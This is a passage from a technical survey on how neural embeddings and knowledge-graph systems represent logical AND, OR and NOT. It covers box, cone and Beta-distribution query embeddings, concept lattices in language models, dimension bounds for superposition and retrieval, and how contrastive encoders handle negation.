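In the two-dimensional picture, "animal" and "flies" are the half-planes where the score is above 2.5. Their intersection is a corner that contains only the sparrow, and their union is the whole plane except for the corner with the brick. Neither is a half-plane, so half-spaces are not closed under AND or OR. They are closed under NOT, because the complement of a half-space is the half-space on the other side of the boundary.

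If we also allow intersections of several half-spaces, the AND of two allowed regions is another allowed region. All these regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Unions are often not convex, and the smallest convex region that contains both half-planes is the whole plane, which includes brick and is the same region we got from the span.

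| Family | AND | OR | NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | no | no | yes |
| Intersections of half-spaces | yes | no | no |
| Boxes | yes | no | no |
| Sectors of a plane | not always | not always | yes |
| Beta distributions | yes, approximately | yes, approximately | yes, approximately |

By De Morgan's laws, a family closed under AND and NOT is also closed under OR. A family of exact shapes that is not closed under OR therefore cannot be closed under both AND and NOT.

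### How Query2box answers a query with OR

A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. *Query2box* represents a box by its centre and an offset, which is the distance from the centre to each side. Entities in the knowledge graph are points, and each link type, such as "wrote", moves a box and enlarges it. The distance from an entity to a box is measured to the box's centre, with full weight on the part outside the box and less on the part inside, so every entity in the box is close to it.

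In the query "Who sang songs written by John Lennon or Paul McCartney?", the OR applies at an intermediate step, because the system has to find the songs before the singers. *Query2box* rewrites the query as "who sang songs written by Lennon" OR "who sang songs written by McCartney". It computes a box for each part and scores each entity by its distance to the nearer box. Taking the smaller distance is the max rule from fuzzy logic, applied to closeness.

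The rewriting is logically exact, but it can make a query much larger. A query that joins n two-way ORs with AND becomes 2ⁿ separate parts, so ten ORs produce 1,024 boxes. Representing every possible union as a single shape would avoid this, but the embedding space would need about as many dimensions as the graph has entities.

The results show that OR requires little of the space beyond good answers to its parts, whereas the system has to learn AND. On FB15k, a standard knowledge graph, one version of the system ranked 60.7 per cent of the correct answers to two-part OR queries in the top three. When that version was trained only on single-link questions, this rose to 65.3 per cent, while its result on two-part AND queries fell from 57.7 to 46.3 per cent.

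*Query2box* has to learn AND because it doesn't use the exact intersection of the boxes. The learned operator takes a weighted average of the centres and shrinks the smaller offset. Suppose two boxes, A and B, cover 0 to 2 and 8 to 10 on some coordinate. Their intersection is empty, but with equal weights the operator returns a box around 5, which lies in neither. *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Hu and Sun, 2021) says that *Query2box* satisfies the law that an entity can't match "A AND B" better than it matches A. Exact intersections do satisfy this law, but the learned operator violates it here, because an entity at 5 matches "A AND B" better than it matches A.

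### Cones and Beta distributions

*ConE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds NOT, which boxes lack, by replacing each coordinate with an angle and each interval with a sector, like a slice of a pie. A sector has two parameters, the direction of its axis and its width, called the aperture. Its complement is also a sector, with the opposite axis and an aperture of 360 degrees minus the original.

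Combining two sectors with AND or OR does not always give a single sector. The union of two narrow sectors that point in different directions is in two pieces, as is the intersection of two 300-degree sectors with opposite axes. For OR, *ConE* keeps a list of separate cones, as *Query2box* does with boxes. For AND, it uses a learned operator that always returns one sector per coordinate. On 8,000 random pairs, the overlap between the learned and the true intersection averaged 61 per cent of their combined area. If the two have equal size, about a quarter of each lies outside the other.

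The complement that Zhang and colleagues describe as exact is exact only for a single angle. A full query uses hundreds of angles, and an entity must fall in the right sector on all of them. An entity therefore fails the query if it is outside at least one sector, but the complement operator requires it to be outside every sector. An entity inside the first sector and outside the second belongs to neither the query nor its computed complement. Negating a query thus requires an OR over coordinates, which a product of sectors can't express.

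Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, use probability distributions instead of regions with a sharp boundary. A Beta distribution spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1 with a density proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1).

When α and β are both above 1, the density has a single hump. Each query has many such distributions, one for each coordinate. The operators act on α and β:

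- AND multiplies the densities, each raised to a weight, with weights that add up to 1. The result is a Beta distribution whose α and β are the weighted averages of the originals.
- NOT replaces α and β with 1/α and 1/β, which turns a hump into a valley.
- OR follows from AND and NOT by De Morgan's laws.

Applying NOT twice returns the original distribution, and "A AND A" is A. But OR is seriously flawed because it always combines two single-humped distributions into one with a single hump, whatever the weights. For example, let A have α = 8 and β = 2, so that its hump is at 0.875, and let B have α = 2 and β = 8, so that its hump is at 0.125. A correct OR would have a hump at each of these positions. With equal weights, OR instead gives α = β = 3.2, which has one hump at 0.5. This is only slightly wider than the result of AND, which has α = β = 5 and a hump in the same place.

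Ren and Leskovec therefore also tested the rewriting method from *Query2box*. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, in per cent, on two-part OR queries for three knowledge graphs. This measure is 100 if the correct answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Shape | How it computes OR | FB15k | FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | separate parts | 37.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
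| Cones | separate parts | 55.7 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Beta distributions | separate parts | 40.1 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Beta distributions | De Morgan | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The first three rows all combine the parts by taking the smallest distance, so cones score highest among them because they answer the parts better. The last two rows compare two forms of OR for the same shape, and keeping the parts separate scores higher on all three graphs. Ren and Leskovec judge the two forms about equally good. This is fair for queries with a further step after the OR, where De Morgan scored 25.4 on FB15k and separate parts scored 25.2, but not for plain OR queries on that graph.

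Errors in NOT also carry over to a De Morgan OR, which uses NOT three times. Chen and colleagues point out that with Beta distributions, a better match with a query doesn't always mean a worse match with its negation. As a result, an entity can match "A OR B" less well than it matches A. Their system applies fuzzy operators directly to the query's embedding, so AND, OR and NOT all work in the same space and require no training.

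*GammaE* (2022) avoids both query rewriting and De Morgan's laws by using Gamma distributions and representing OR as a mixture, a weighted sum of the two densities, which can keep the peaks of both. But a mixture of two different Gamma distributions is generally not a Gamma distribution, so the family is closed under OR only if it includes mixtures, which need more parameters as the number of components grows.

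### Formal concept analysis on six animals

The systems above train their embedding spaces for logic. Xiong's lattice representation hypothesis is that the embeddings of ordinary language models already contain a lattice of concepts, meaning an ordering in which every pair of concepts has a meet and a join.

The hypothesis builds on formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for deriving concepts from a table of objects and attributes. Xiong illustrates it with six animals:

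| Animal | flies | hunts | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eagle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wolf | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| snake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| frog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A formal concept is a set of objects, called the extent, together with a set of attributes, called the intent. The intent must contain every attribute that all the objects share, and the extent must contain every object that has all those attributes. In the example, the dove and the eagle share only the attribute "flies", and no other animal flies, so the extent {dove, eagle} and the intent {flies} form a concept. The dove's only attribute is "flies", which the eagle also has, so no concept has only the dove in its extent.

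Repeating this for every set of animals gives seven concepts:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| all six animals | none |
| dove, eagle | flies |
| eagle, wolf, snake | hunts |
| snake, frog, fish | swims |
| eagle | flies, hunts |
| snake | hunts, swims |
| no animals | flies, hunts, swims |

One concept is below another if its extent lies inside the other's, or equivalently if its intent includes the other's. A narrower concept therefore requires more attributes.

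We find the meet of two concepts by intersecting their extents. The meet of "flies" and "hunts" contains the eagle, which is the same result as "flies AND hunts". To find the join, we keep only the attributes in both intents and then collect every animal that has them. The eagle and the snake share only "hunts", so the join of their concepts also contains the wolf, while "eagle OR snake" contains only the eagle and the snake. The intents of "flies" and "hunts" share no attributes, so their join contains all six animals, including the frog and the fish, which neither fly nor hunt.

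The difference between join and OR therefore depends on the attributes in the table. If we added the attribute "flies or hunts", the union of the dove, eagle, wolf and snake would become a concept, and the join would equal the OR. In general, the two are equal exactly when some set of attributes is shared by everything in the union and by nothing else.

The distributive law fails here too. The join of "hunts" and "swims" contains all six animals, so its meet with "flies" contains the dove and the eagle. But the meet of "flies" and "hunts" contains only the eagle, and the meet of "flies" and "swims" is empty, so the join of these two meets contains only the eagle. NOT is also missing, because no concept contains exactly the four animals that don't fly.

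The right operation depends on the purpose. Someone who searches for "dog or wolf" doesn't want pages about foxes, so the search needs a union. Someone who asks what dogs and wolves have in common wants "canine", which is the join.

### From attribute directions to a lattice

Xiong builds the table from embeddings. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and an animal has the attribute if its score along the direction is above the threshold. The direction comes from the regularised linear discriminant, and the threshold is midway between the average scores of the two classes. A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces of its attributes. A soft version of the model turns the distance from the threshold into a degree of membership between 0 and 1.

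If the directions are linearly independent, subtracting the right vector from every embedding moves all the thresholds to zero. In the two-dimensional picture, where both thresholds are 2.5, that vector is (0.5, 3.5). Each concept then becomes a cone with its tip at the origin.

Xiong proves that this construction always yields a lattice, but the proof doesn't depend on language models. Any set of directions and thresholds gives a table of ones and zeros, and any such table, even one filled in at random, gives a lattice under formal concept analysis. In the appendix, Xiong describes this step as a standard result. The theorem shows that the construction is consistent, but evidence about language models has to come from comparing the lattice with what we know about the concepts.

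### The inclusion score

To compare two concepts, Xiong scales their profiles of average attribute scores to length 1. If π_A(m) is the value for concept A on attribute m, the degree to which A falls under B is

inclusion of A in B = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over all attributes. The function σ squeezes A's value into the range from 0 to 1, and φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B. A scores high if it has the attributes that matter for B.

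Suppose the two attributes are "flies" and "hunts", and that "bird" has the profile (1, 0) and "eagle" has (0.71, 0.71). The inclusion of "eagle" in "bird" is 0.67, and the inclusion of "bird" in "eagle" is 0.62, so the score puts the two in the right order. But the inclusion of "bird" in itself is only 0.65, which is lower than the inclusion of "eagle" in "bird". Since no value in a profile of length 1 can exceed 1, the score always lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

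The problem gets worse with more attributes. With 100 attributes, a typical value in a profile is about 0.1 or −0.1. The weight φ then varies only between about 0.64 and 0.74, so attributes that B lacks count almost as much as those it has. The score can depend more on A's average value over all attributes than on whether A has the attributes of B. The score could still help order concepts by generality, since specific concepts tend to have more attributes, but it would not measure containment.

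### Two conflicting definitions of meet and join

In the formal definition, the meet of A and B has all the attributes of both, as in formal concept analysis. Xiong's profile rule, which takes the smaller value on each attribute for the meet and the larger for the join, contradicts this. On the attributes "flies", "hunts" and "swims", the concept "flies" has the profile (1, 0, 0) and "hunts" has (0, 1, 0):

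| | Formal concept analysis | Xiong's profile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Join | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The profile rule has the two operations the wrong way round, which is why it turned "dog" and "aeroplane" into a sparrow.

The formal definition of the join combines three versions that are not equivalent. The first is the least concept above both concepts, the second is the union of their regions, and the third, meant as an approximation, is the cone spanned by the attribute directions. For "flies" and "hunts", the least concept above both contains all six animals, while the union contains four. In two dimensions with perpendicular directions, the cone is the region where both attributes are present, which is the meet and contains only the eagle.

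### What the experiments found

Xiong tested the idea with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on five domains of WordNet, ranging in size from 1,009 concepts (events) to 7,704 (plants). WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o proposed 60 to 184 yes-or-no attributes for each domain and decided which concepts had them. Each concept's embedding was the average of its synonyms' last-layer embeddings.

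The first test predicted GPT-4o's labels from the embeddings. The second used the inclusion score to predict whether WordNet places one concept under another. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the three models, in per cent, for the discriminant directions and for a baseline based on class averages:

| Domain | Attributes, discriminant | Attributes, averages | Ordering, discriminant | Ordering, averages |
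|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82–83 | 50–64 | 72–77 | 63–67 |
| Plants | 82–83 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 61–64 |
| Food | 78–80 | 51–68 | 62–76 | 51–56 |
| Events | 70–72 | 52–64 | 62–68 | 55–59 |
| Cognition | 74–75 | 56–68 | 61–70 | 53–57 |

Random directions scored 45 to 50 per cent on attributes and 33 to 51 per cent on ordering. The discriminant scored higher than the averages everywhere except on ordering plants in Mistral, where it scored 57.1 per cent and the averages scored 60.5. Larger LLaMA-3 models did somewhat better on physical domains and much better on abstract ones.

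The attribute result is the stronger of the two. It shows that many attributes correspond fairly well to half-spaces, as the hypothesis requires. But the labels are one language model's judgments, so the test partly measures agreement between language models. WordNet also contains many closely related entries, such as breeds of dog. If some breeds were in the training set and others in the test set, a direction could score well by separating dogs from other things, without representing the attribute.

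The ordering results still need to be compared with GPT-4o's own table. If that table also recovers only about 75 per cent of WordNet's ordering, the embeddings lose almost nothing, but if it recovers nearly all of it, they lose a good deal. An F1 score in the seventies also means many pairs are wrong, and a lattice needs a consistent order. If the model places "terrier" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal" but not "terrier" under "animal", the result is not an ordering.

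### Checking the reported meets and joins

Xiong also lists the ten highest-ranked words for the meet and join of several pairs. These are the first few for three of them:

| Pair | Join | Meet |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | predator, animal, canine, meat-eater | dog, hound, puppy, terrier |
| horse, zebra | equid, hoofed, animal, ungulate | horse, pony, stallion, mare |
| cat, lion | predator, feline, animal, meat-eater | cat, kitten, tiger, panther |

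Many of the joins are reasonable general terms. They are joins in the sense of formal concept analysis, not ORs, because "canine" also includes foxes and "predator" also includes sharks. Some entries further down can't be joins. "Stallion", in the sense of a male horse, excludes zebras but appears in the join of "horse" and "zebra", and "pet" appears in the join of "dog" and "wolf".

The meets are worse. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so their meet should be empty, yet the list contains ponies and mares. If "cat" is read broadly enough to include lions, the meet of the third pair should be "lion", which isn't among the ten words. The lists look more like words close to one or both of the inputs. A ranking also always returns some words, so it can't represent an empty meet.

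The general terms appear under "join", the opposite of what we would expect from the profile rule. The code may not follow the printed formula, or the ranking may depend more on general similarity than on the choice between the smaller and the larger value.

To avoid empty meets in the quantitative test, Xiong drew 200 pairs of concepts per domain that share at least one descendant and one ancestor in WordNet, then ranked candidates for each pair's meet and join. The method ranked the correct answers higher than random scores or similarity to the average of the two embeddings did, with the largest gains in physical domains.

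This selection also makes the test less informative about OR. The animal data are nearly a tree. They contain 7,342 concepts and 7,473 "is a kind of" links, and a strict tree would have 7,341 links, so fewer than 2 per cent of the animals can have a second parent. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one contains the other. Unless the sampling excluded such cases, most of the pairs probably resemble "dog" and "canine", whose join is "canine". The OR of these pairs is the same as their join, so we can't tell from a high score which one the operator computes. A better test would use pairs such as "dog" and "wolf" and count how often the result includes foxes.

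### Categories as polytopes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept's members, whereas Xiong starts from its attributes. It gives each feature, such as "is an animal", a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. In theory, every word for an animal then has the same score along the "animal" vector. Because the vector's length is fixed, the concept can be treated as a point and connected to other concepts.

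A category with several possible values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, becomes a polytope, the convex hull of the values' vectors, which contains all their weighted averages. Park and colleagues prove that k values form a simplex with k corners if embeddings exist that give the values every possible combination of probabilities. A simplex with three corners is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron.

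In a hierarchy of concepts, the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular vector, so "mammal" is "animal" plus a perpendicular vector for what is specific to mammals. For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). Every point on the line between "mammal" and "bird" then has 1 as its first coordinate, so it keeps the full "animal" component.

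This line is a better candidate for "mammal OR bird" than the span because it excludes the origin. But its midpoint, (1, 0.5, 0.5), has only half of what is specific to each class. The line also leaves out actual mammals, since the vector for "dog" includes a component specific to dogs that puts it off the line. The polytope therefore represents the question "which class of animal is it?" and its possible answers, rather than the set of things that are mammals or birds.

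In this example, the join of "mammal" and "bird" is found by taking the smaller value on each coordinate, which gives (1, 0, 0), or "animal". Taking the larger value gives (1, 1, 1), something that is both a mammal and a bird. This agrees with formal concept analysis and again reverses Xiong's profile rule.

Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma and LLaMA-3 using more than 900 WordNet concepts. In Gemma-2B, the similarity between two concepts' vectors followed their distance in the WordNet hierarchy. The polytopes are weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that sets of unrelated words also form polytopes.

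The hierarchy may also arise from something simpler than a built-in system of logical concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another. In word embeddings, the directions of greatest variance separate broad branches of WordNet, and directions with less variance separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in language models. The right angles need only be approximate. On this account, "dog" and "wolf" share a direction because they occur in similar contexts, so an analyst can find "canine" even if the network never computes a join.

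## How many dimensions the operators need

The operators described so far combine a few concepts at a time, but a language model has to store far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 perpendicular directions, so any further concept needs a direction that overlaps with others. Researchers call this way of storing extra concepts superposition. The number of dimensions needed depends on whether the space must only keep concepts distinct, let a probe read each one, or give every OR its own vector or region.

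### Shrinking a space without losing distances

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is enough to keep points apart. Take any n points and an error ε between 0 and 1. If

d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

then some linear map takes the points into d dimensions and multiplies every squared distance between two of them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a million points and ε = 0.2, this gives 3,189 dimensions, and no distance changes by more than about 11 per cent. The original number of dimensions doesn't matter, and a billion points would need only 4,783. One can find such a map by trying random projections.

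The lemma protects the distances between pairs of points. It doesn't protect the ability to separate any chosen group of points from the rest, which arbitrary ORs require. If each of a million points has an axis to itself, a probe can separate any group by adding up the axes of its members. In d dimensions, the number of groups that a probe with a threshold can separate from among n points is at most

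2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four corners of the square of concept scores, this gives 14 of the 16 groups, all except XOR and its negation. The share falls to half when n = 2(d + 1) and to almost nothing when n is much larger. With a million points in 3,189 dimensions, nearly all groups are out of reach of a single threshold.

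Compression can also leave two concepts readable while losing their combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two concepts that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If those are "animal" and "flies", the dog is at 1, the aeroplane at −1, and both the brick and the sparrow at 0. One ReLU unit can read "animal" from the positive side and another "flies" from the negative side. But the AND is lost completely, because the sparrow and the brick have the same embedding, and adding the two readings gives XOR instead of OR. An average over ordinary inputs would hardly reveal the problem if each concept were independently present in 1 per cent of them. Both readings would be wrong only on flying animals, which would make up one input in 10,000, and each would account for about 99 per cent of the variance in its concept.

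### Reading many concepts at once

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a space needs if linear probes are to read all m concepts. They assume that each embedding is an exact weighted sum of representation vectors, with concept strengths between −1 and 1 and at most k concepts present at once. Every score must be within ε of the true strength on every such input. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that at least a constant times

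(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

is necessary. The constants depend on ε.

The k² arises because interference from the active concepts adds up. Suppose the dot product of any two concept directions is at most μ in size, and each direction serves as its own probe. Each concept present can then shift another concept's score by up to μ, so k concepts can shift it by up to kμ. To keep this shift within ε, μ must be at most ε/k. Random directions achieve this with slightly more than 4 ln m/μ² dimensions, which is 4k² ln m/ε² when μ = ε/k. The dot products of random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so ten times as many active concepts, which require dot products a tenth as large, need a hundred times as many dimensions.

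Using separate probe and representation vectors doesn't avoid this requirement. The m × m matrix of dot products between probes and representation vectors has rank at most d. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry elsewhere, and the same holds for the rows and columns of any large group of concepts. If d is too small, there are therefore enough interfering pairs that some probe responds with magnitude greater than ε/k to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input with those k concepts shifts the score by more than ε. Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for probes that only need a yes-or-no output, and adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't lower it.

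Non-linear reading needs far fewer dimensions. The standard method finds the list of concept strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the given embedding. With suitable representation vectors, it recovers the strengths exactly in a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). The table compares linear and non-linear reading for a million concepts, with ε = 0.5 for the linear probes, which is enough for a yes-or-no answer. The last column leaves out a constant factor.

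| Concepts present (k) | Enough for linear probes, 4k² ln m/ε² | Non-linear reading, k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 14 |
| 4 | 3,537 | 50 |
| 10 | 22,105 | 115 |
| 100 | 2.2 million | 921 |

With 100 concepts present, the linear construction needs more dimensions than there are concepts, so giving each concept its own axis would take fewer. The non-linear method has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, which neither a probe nor a single network layer does. Well-separated directions are also not enough for this method to work. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, spaced as far apart as possible at 120 degrees. They add up to zero, so no method can distinguish an input with all three concepts from an input with none.

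These guarantees cover the worst combination of concepts, and typical combinations are easier. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the score of an absent concept has a standard deviation of √(k/4096). For a threshold of 0.5 and a million stored concepts, this gives:

| Concepts present | Standard deviation | False alarms per input | Wrong ORs over 1,000 absent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
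| 20 | 0.07 | practically none | practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 | about 50% |

So a space of this size guarantees correct answers for only four concepts at a time but in practice works well with 20. An OR over many concepts fails long before individual concepts become unreadable, because one false alarm can make it wrong. A real model's directions aren't random, and nobody knows how many concepts are present in a typical input, so the table shows only how the errors grow.

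### A single region for every OR

If a probe reads each concept and then combines the scores, OR needs no extra dimensions. It needs many more when the result of each OR has to be a single object in the space that further operators can use. *Query2box* proves how many for systems that give each query one embedding and return every entity within a fixed distance of it.

The theorem uses the VC dimension of a family of regions, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given any two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, but given three points, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one.

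If M queries without OR have answer sets that don't overlap, the system's regions need a VC dimension of at least M to represent every query built with AND and OR exactly. The proof uses one answer from each set. When any of the M queries are joined with OR, the resulting region must contain the answers chosen for those queries and none of the other chosen answers. The regions must therefore be able to divide the M points in all 2^M possible ways.

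In d dimensions, half-spaces have a VC dimension of d + 1 and boxes have a VC dimension of 2d. *Query2box* reports 13,365 queries, no two of which share an answer, in the knowledge graph FB15k, which has 14,951 entities. Its experiments used 400 dimensions, where boxes have a VC dimension of only 800.

The theorem sets a minimum VC dimension rather than a minimum number of coordinates, so a family of irregular enough shapes could satisfy it in a small space. It also requires every possible union to be represented exactly, including unions of thousands of unrelated sets that nobody would ask for. *Query2box* avoids this requirement by keeping a separate box for each alternative in an OR query.

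### Returning any k documents

A more realistic demand is that a search engine can return any small set of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) study this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, for engines that give each query and each document one vector and rank documents by dot product. They ask how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every set of k documents, some query vector ranks those k above all others.

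If the scores may be arbitrarily close together, 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents. To see why for k = 2, number the documents t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents a and b, choose the query whose dot product with document t is a constant minus (t − a)²(t − b)². This score is highest at a and b and lower everywhere else. For documents 1 and 3, the query is (24, −22, 8, −1):

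| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | −55 |

A linear score in four dimensions can thus select "document 1 or document 3" and leave out document 2. But the vector of the millionth document contains the number 10²⁴. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 makes the differences between scores too small for a computer's usual precision.

Weller and colleagues therefore require a margin: with all vectors of length 1, each wanted document must score at least 2γ higher than each unwanted one. They prove that the number of dimensions is then at least

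d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

Because of the margin, the query vectors for any two different sets of documents must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

For γ = 0.1, the minimum numbers of dimensions are:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
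|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

According to Weller and colleagues, most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research embeddings have about 4,096. By the bound, many systems therefore can't return every set of 1,000 documents, but it doesn't rule out returning every pair. OR doesn't require returning every set of documents, so it may need fewer dimensions. Suppose an engine has 10,000 concepts, each with the same number of documents, and no document belongs to more than one concept. There are about 50 million ORs of two concepts, and the same volume argument gives a minimum of only 8 dimensions for them, however many documents each concept has. The argument doesn't show that 8 dimensions would be enough.

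To see what is achievable, Weller and colleagues skipped the language model and adjusted the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents was the top result for some query. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, although the bound with γ = 0.1 is 4. The construction with powers of t also needs only 4, so the difficulty is finding vectors with usable margins, not a strict geometric limit. They extrapolate from small experiments to estimate that 1,024 dimensions can handle all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs from about 250 million.

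Real embedding models fail much earlier. The LIMIT dataset contains short texts about what invented people like, and queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The small version has 46 documents, and nearly every pair of them is the answer to some query. Directly adjusted vectors solved this version in 12 dimensions, but the best embedding model, with up to 4,096 dimensions, returned fewer than 60 per cent of the correct documents in its top two results. Training a model on similar examples barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and queries together, answered every query correctly. Since 12 dimensions were enough, the number of dimensions can't explain the embedding models' failures on 46 documents, although cutting a model's vectors to fewer dimensions usually lowered its score.

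### Computing ANDs and ORs with shared neurons

These limits apply to storing concepts in a space and reading them out. A network that uses logic also has to compute new concepts from old ones, and the number of neurons limits how many it can compute. One neuron can compute the AND of two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, as ReLU(a + b − 1). Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 concepts this way would take 499,500 neurons.

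*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows how the pairs can share neurons. Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when at least two of those inputs are. We read the AND of two concepts by averaging the neurons whose subsets include both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each watching every one of the 1,000 concepts with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then watch any given pair. If five concepts are present, the average of these neurons is typically:

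| Of the two concepts, present | Average output |
|---|---|
| both | 1.3 |
| one | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.09 |

When both concepts are present, each of the 100 neurons outputs at least 1, so their average is at least 1. A threshold of 0.9 therefore never misses an AND, and it very rarely gives a false positive. The network computes 499,500 ANDs with a fiftieth as many neurons. This works only because few concepts are present at once. If 20 were present, the average for a pair with only one member present would be 1.9, far above the threshold.

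Other formulas follow by adding and subtracting ANDs:

- A OR B = A + B − (A AND B)
- (A OR B) AND C = (A AND C) + (B AND C) − (A AND B AND C)

Any Boolean formula can be written as a sum of this kind. An AND of n inputs needs neurons that subtract n − 1 instead of 1 and connect to a larger share of the inputs. Long formulas can require very many ANDs, so computing them in stages, with a few gates per layer, is more efficient. Small errors would then build up from layer to layer. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) prevents this by restoring exact values between layers, setting anything above 3/4 to 1 and anything below 1/4 to 0.

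For m concepts, of which a fixed number are active at once, the number of neurons needed to compute all pairwise ANDs grows only as log⁸ m/ε², where ε is the allowed error. If the concepts are already in superposition when they reach the layer, it grows roughly as √m/ε². These formulas describe very large networks and are of little use for estimating the size of real ones. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million concepts. With ε = 0.1, that becomes 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs (500 billion). The 1,000-concept example works with far fewer neurons because it tolerates rare errors and uses a threshold.

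Computing a freely chosen list of gates is harder than computing all pairs in a fixed order, because the weights must record which gates to compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves that a network with a fixed number of layers of width w, and a fixed number of bits per weight, can be set to compute any such list only if the list has at most about w²/log w gates. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about 1.4 million gates, ignoring constant factors. The same width can store exponentially many concepts, so computing a given number of concepts takes much more width than storing them.

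### Whether trained networks share neurons this way

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* also proves that all pairwise ANDs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, and suggests that this may explain the XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B. A probe for "A AND B" or "A OR B" could then succeed even if the network never uses either. But in Marks's control with shuffled weights, probes couldn't read the XOR of unrelated features. The theorem assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1 and a readout calculated from the known weights, so a probe trained on noisy data may not find the readout that the theorem guarantees.

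Shi and colleagues review experiments on whether training leads to shared neurons. In the first, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. It had a lower error than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that the neurons were shared. A later study traced the advantage to the set-up, which had accidentally mixed some inputs into the target outputs. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

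A third study removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it learned to share neurons between inputs. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the output changed to match in every pair they tested. Training can therefore find a shared code, but in this task it did so only when the penalty for ignoring an input was large enough. The network that Newgas trained on pairwise ANDs also shares its neurons, but it had to output every pair, whereas a language model needs only the combinations that help it predict text.

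## What encoders do with the words "and", "or" and "not"

The operators described so far act on vectors, regions or scores. In a search for "dogs or wolves", the operator is a word, and a neural network encodes it with the rest of the query. Many search engines use a contrastive encoder, which learns from matching pairs, such as a photo and its caption or a question and a page that answers it. Training moves the vectors of matching items closer together and those of mismatched items further apart. The engine ranks items by a similarity score, which is the dot product of the query's vector and the item's vector after both are scaled to length 1. CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP compare text with images, while E5 and BGE compare texts. The encoder processes the query and the item separately, so the word "or" can affect a ranking only by changing the query's vector.

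### Opposite queries with nearly the same scores

*NSFL* gives some of BLIP's scores for pictures of a dog:

| Second concept | In the picture? | "dog" | Second concept alone | "dog and …" | "dog but not …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | no | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| man | yes | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.44 | not given |

The picture shows a dog and no giraffe, but the false description "dog and giraffe" scores slightly higher than the true description "dog but not giraffe". The false description's score is also close to the average of the scores for "dog" and "giraffe".

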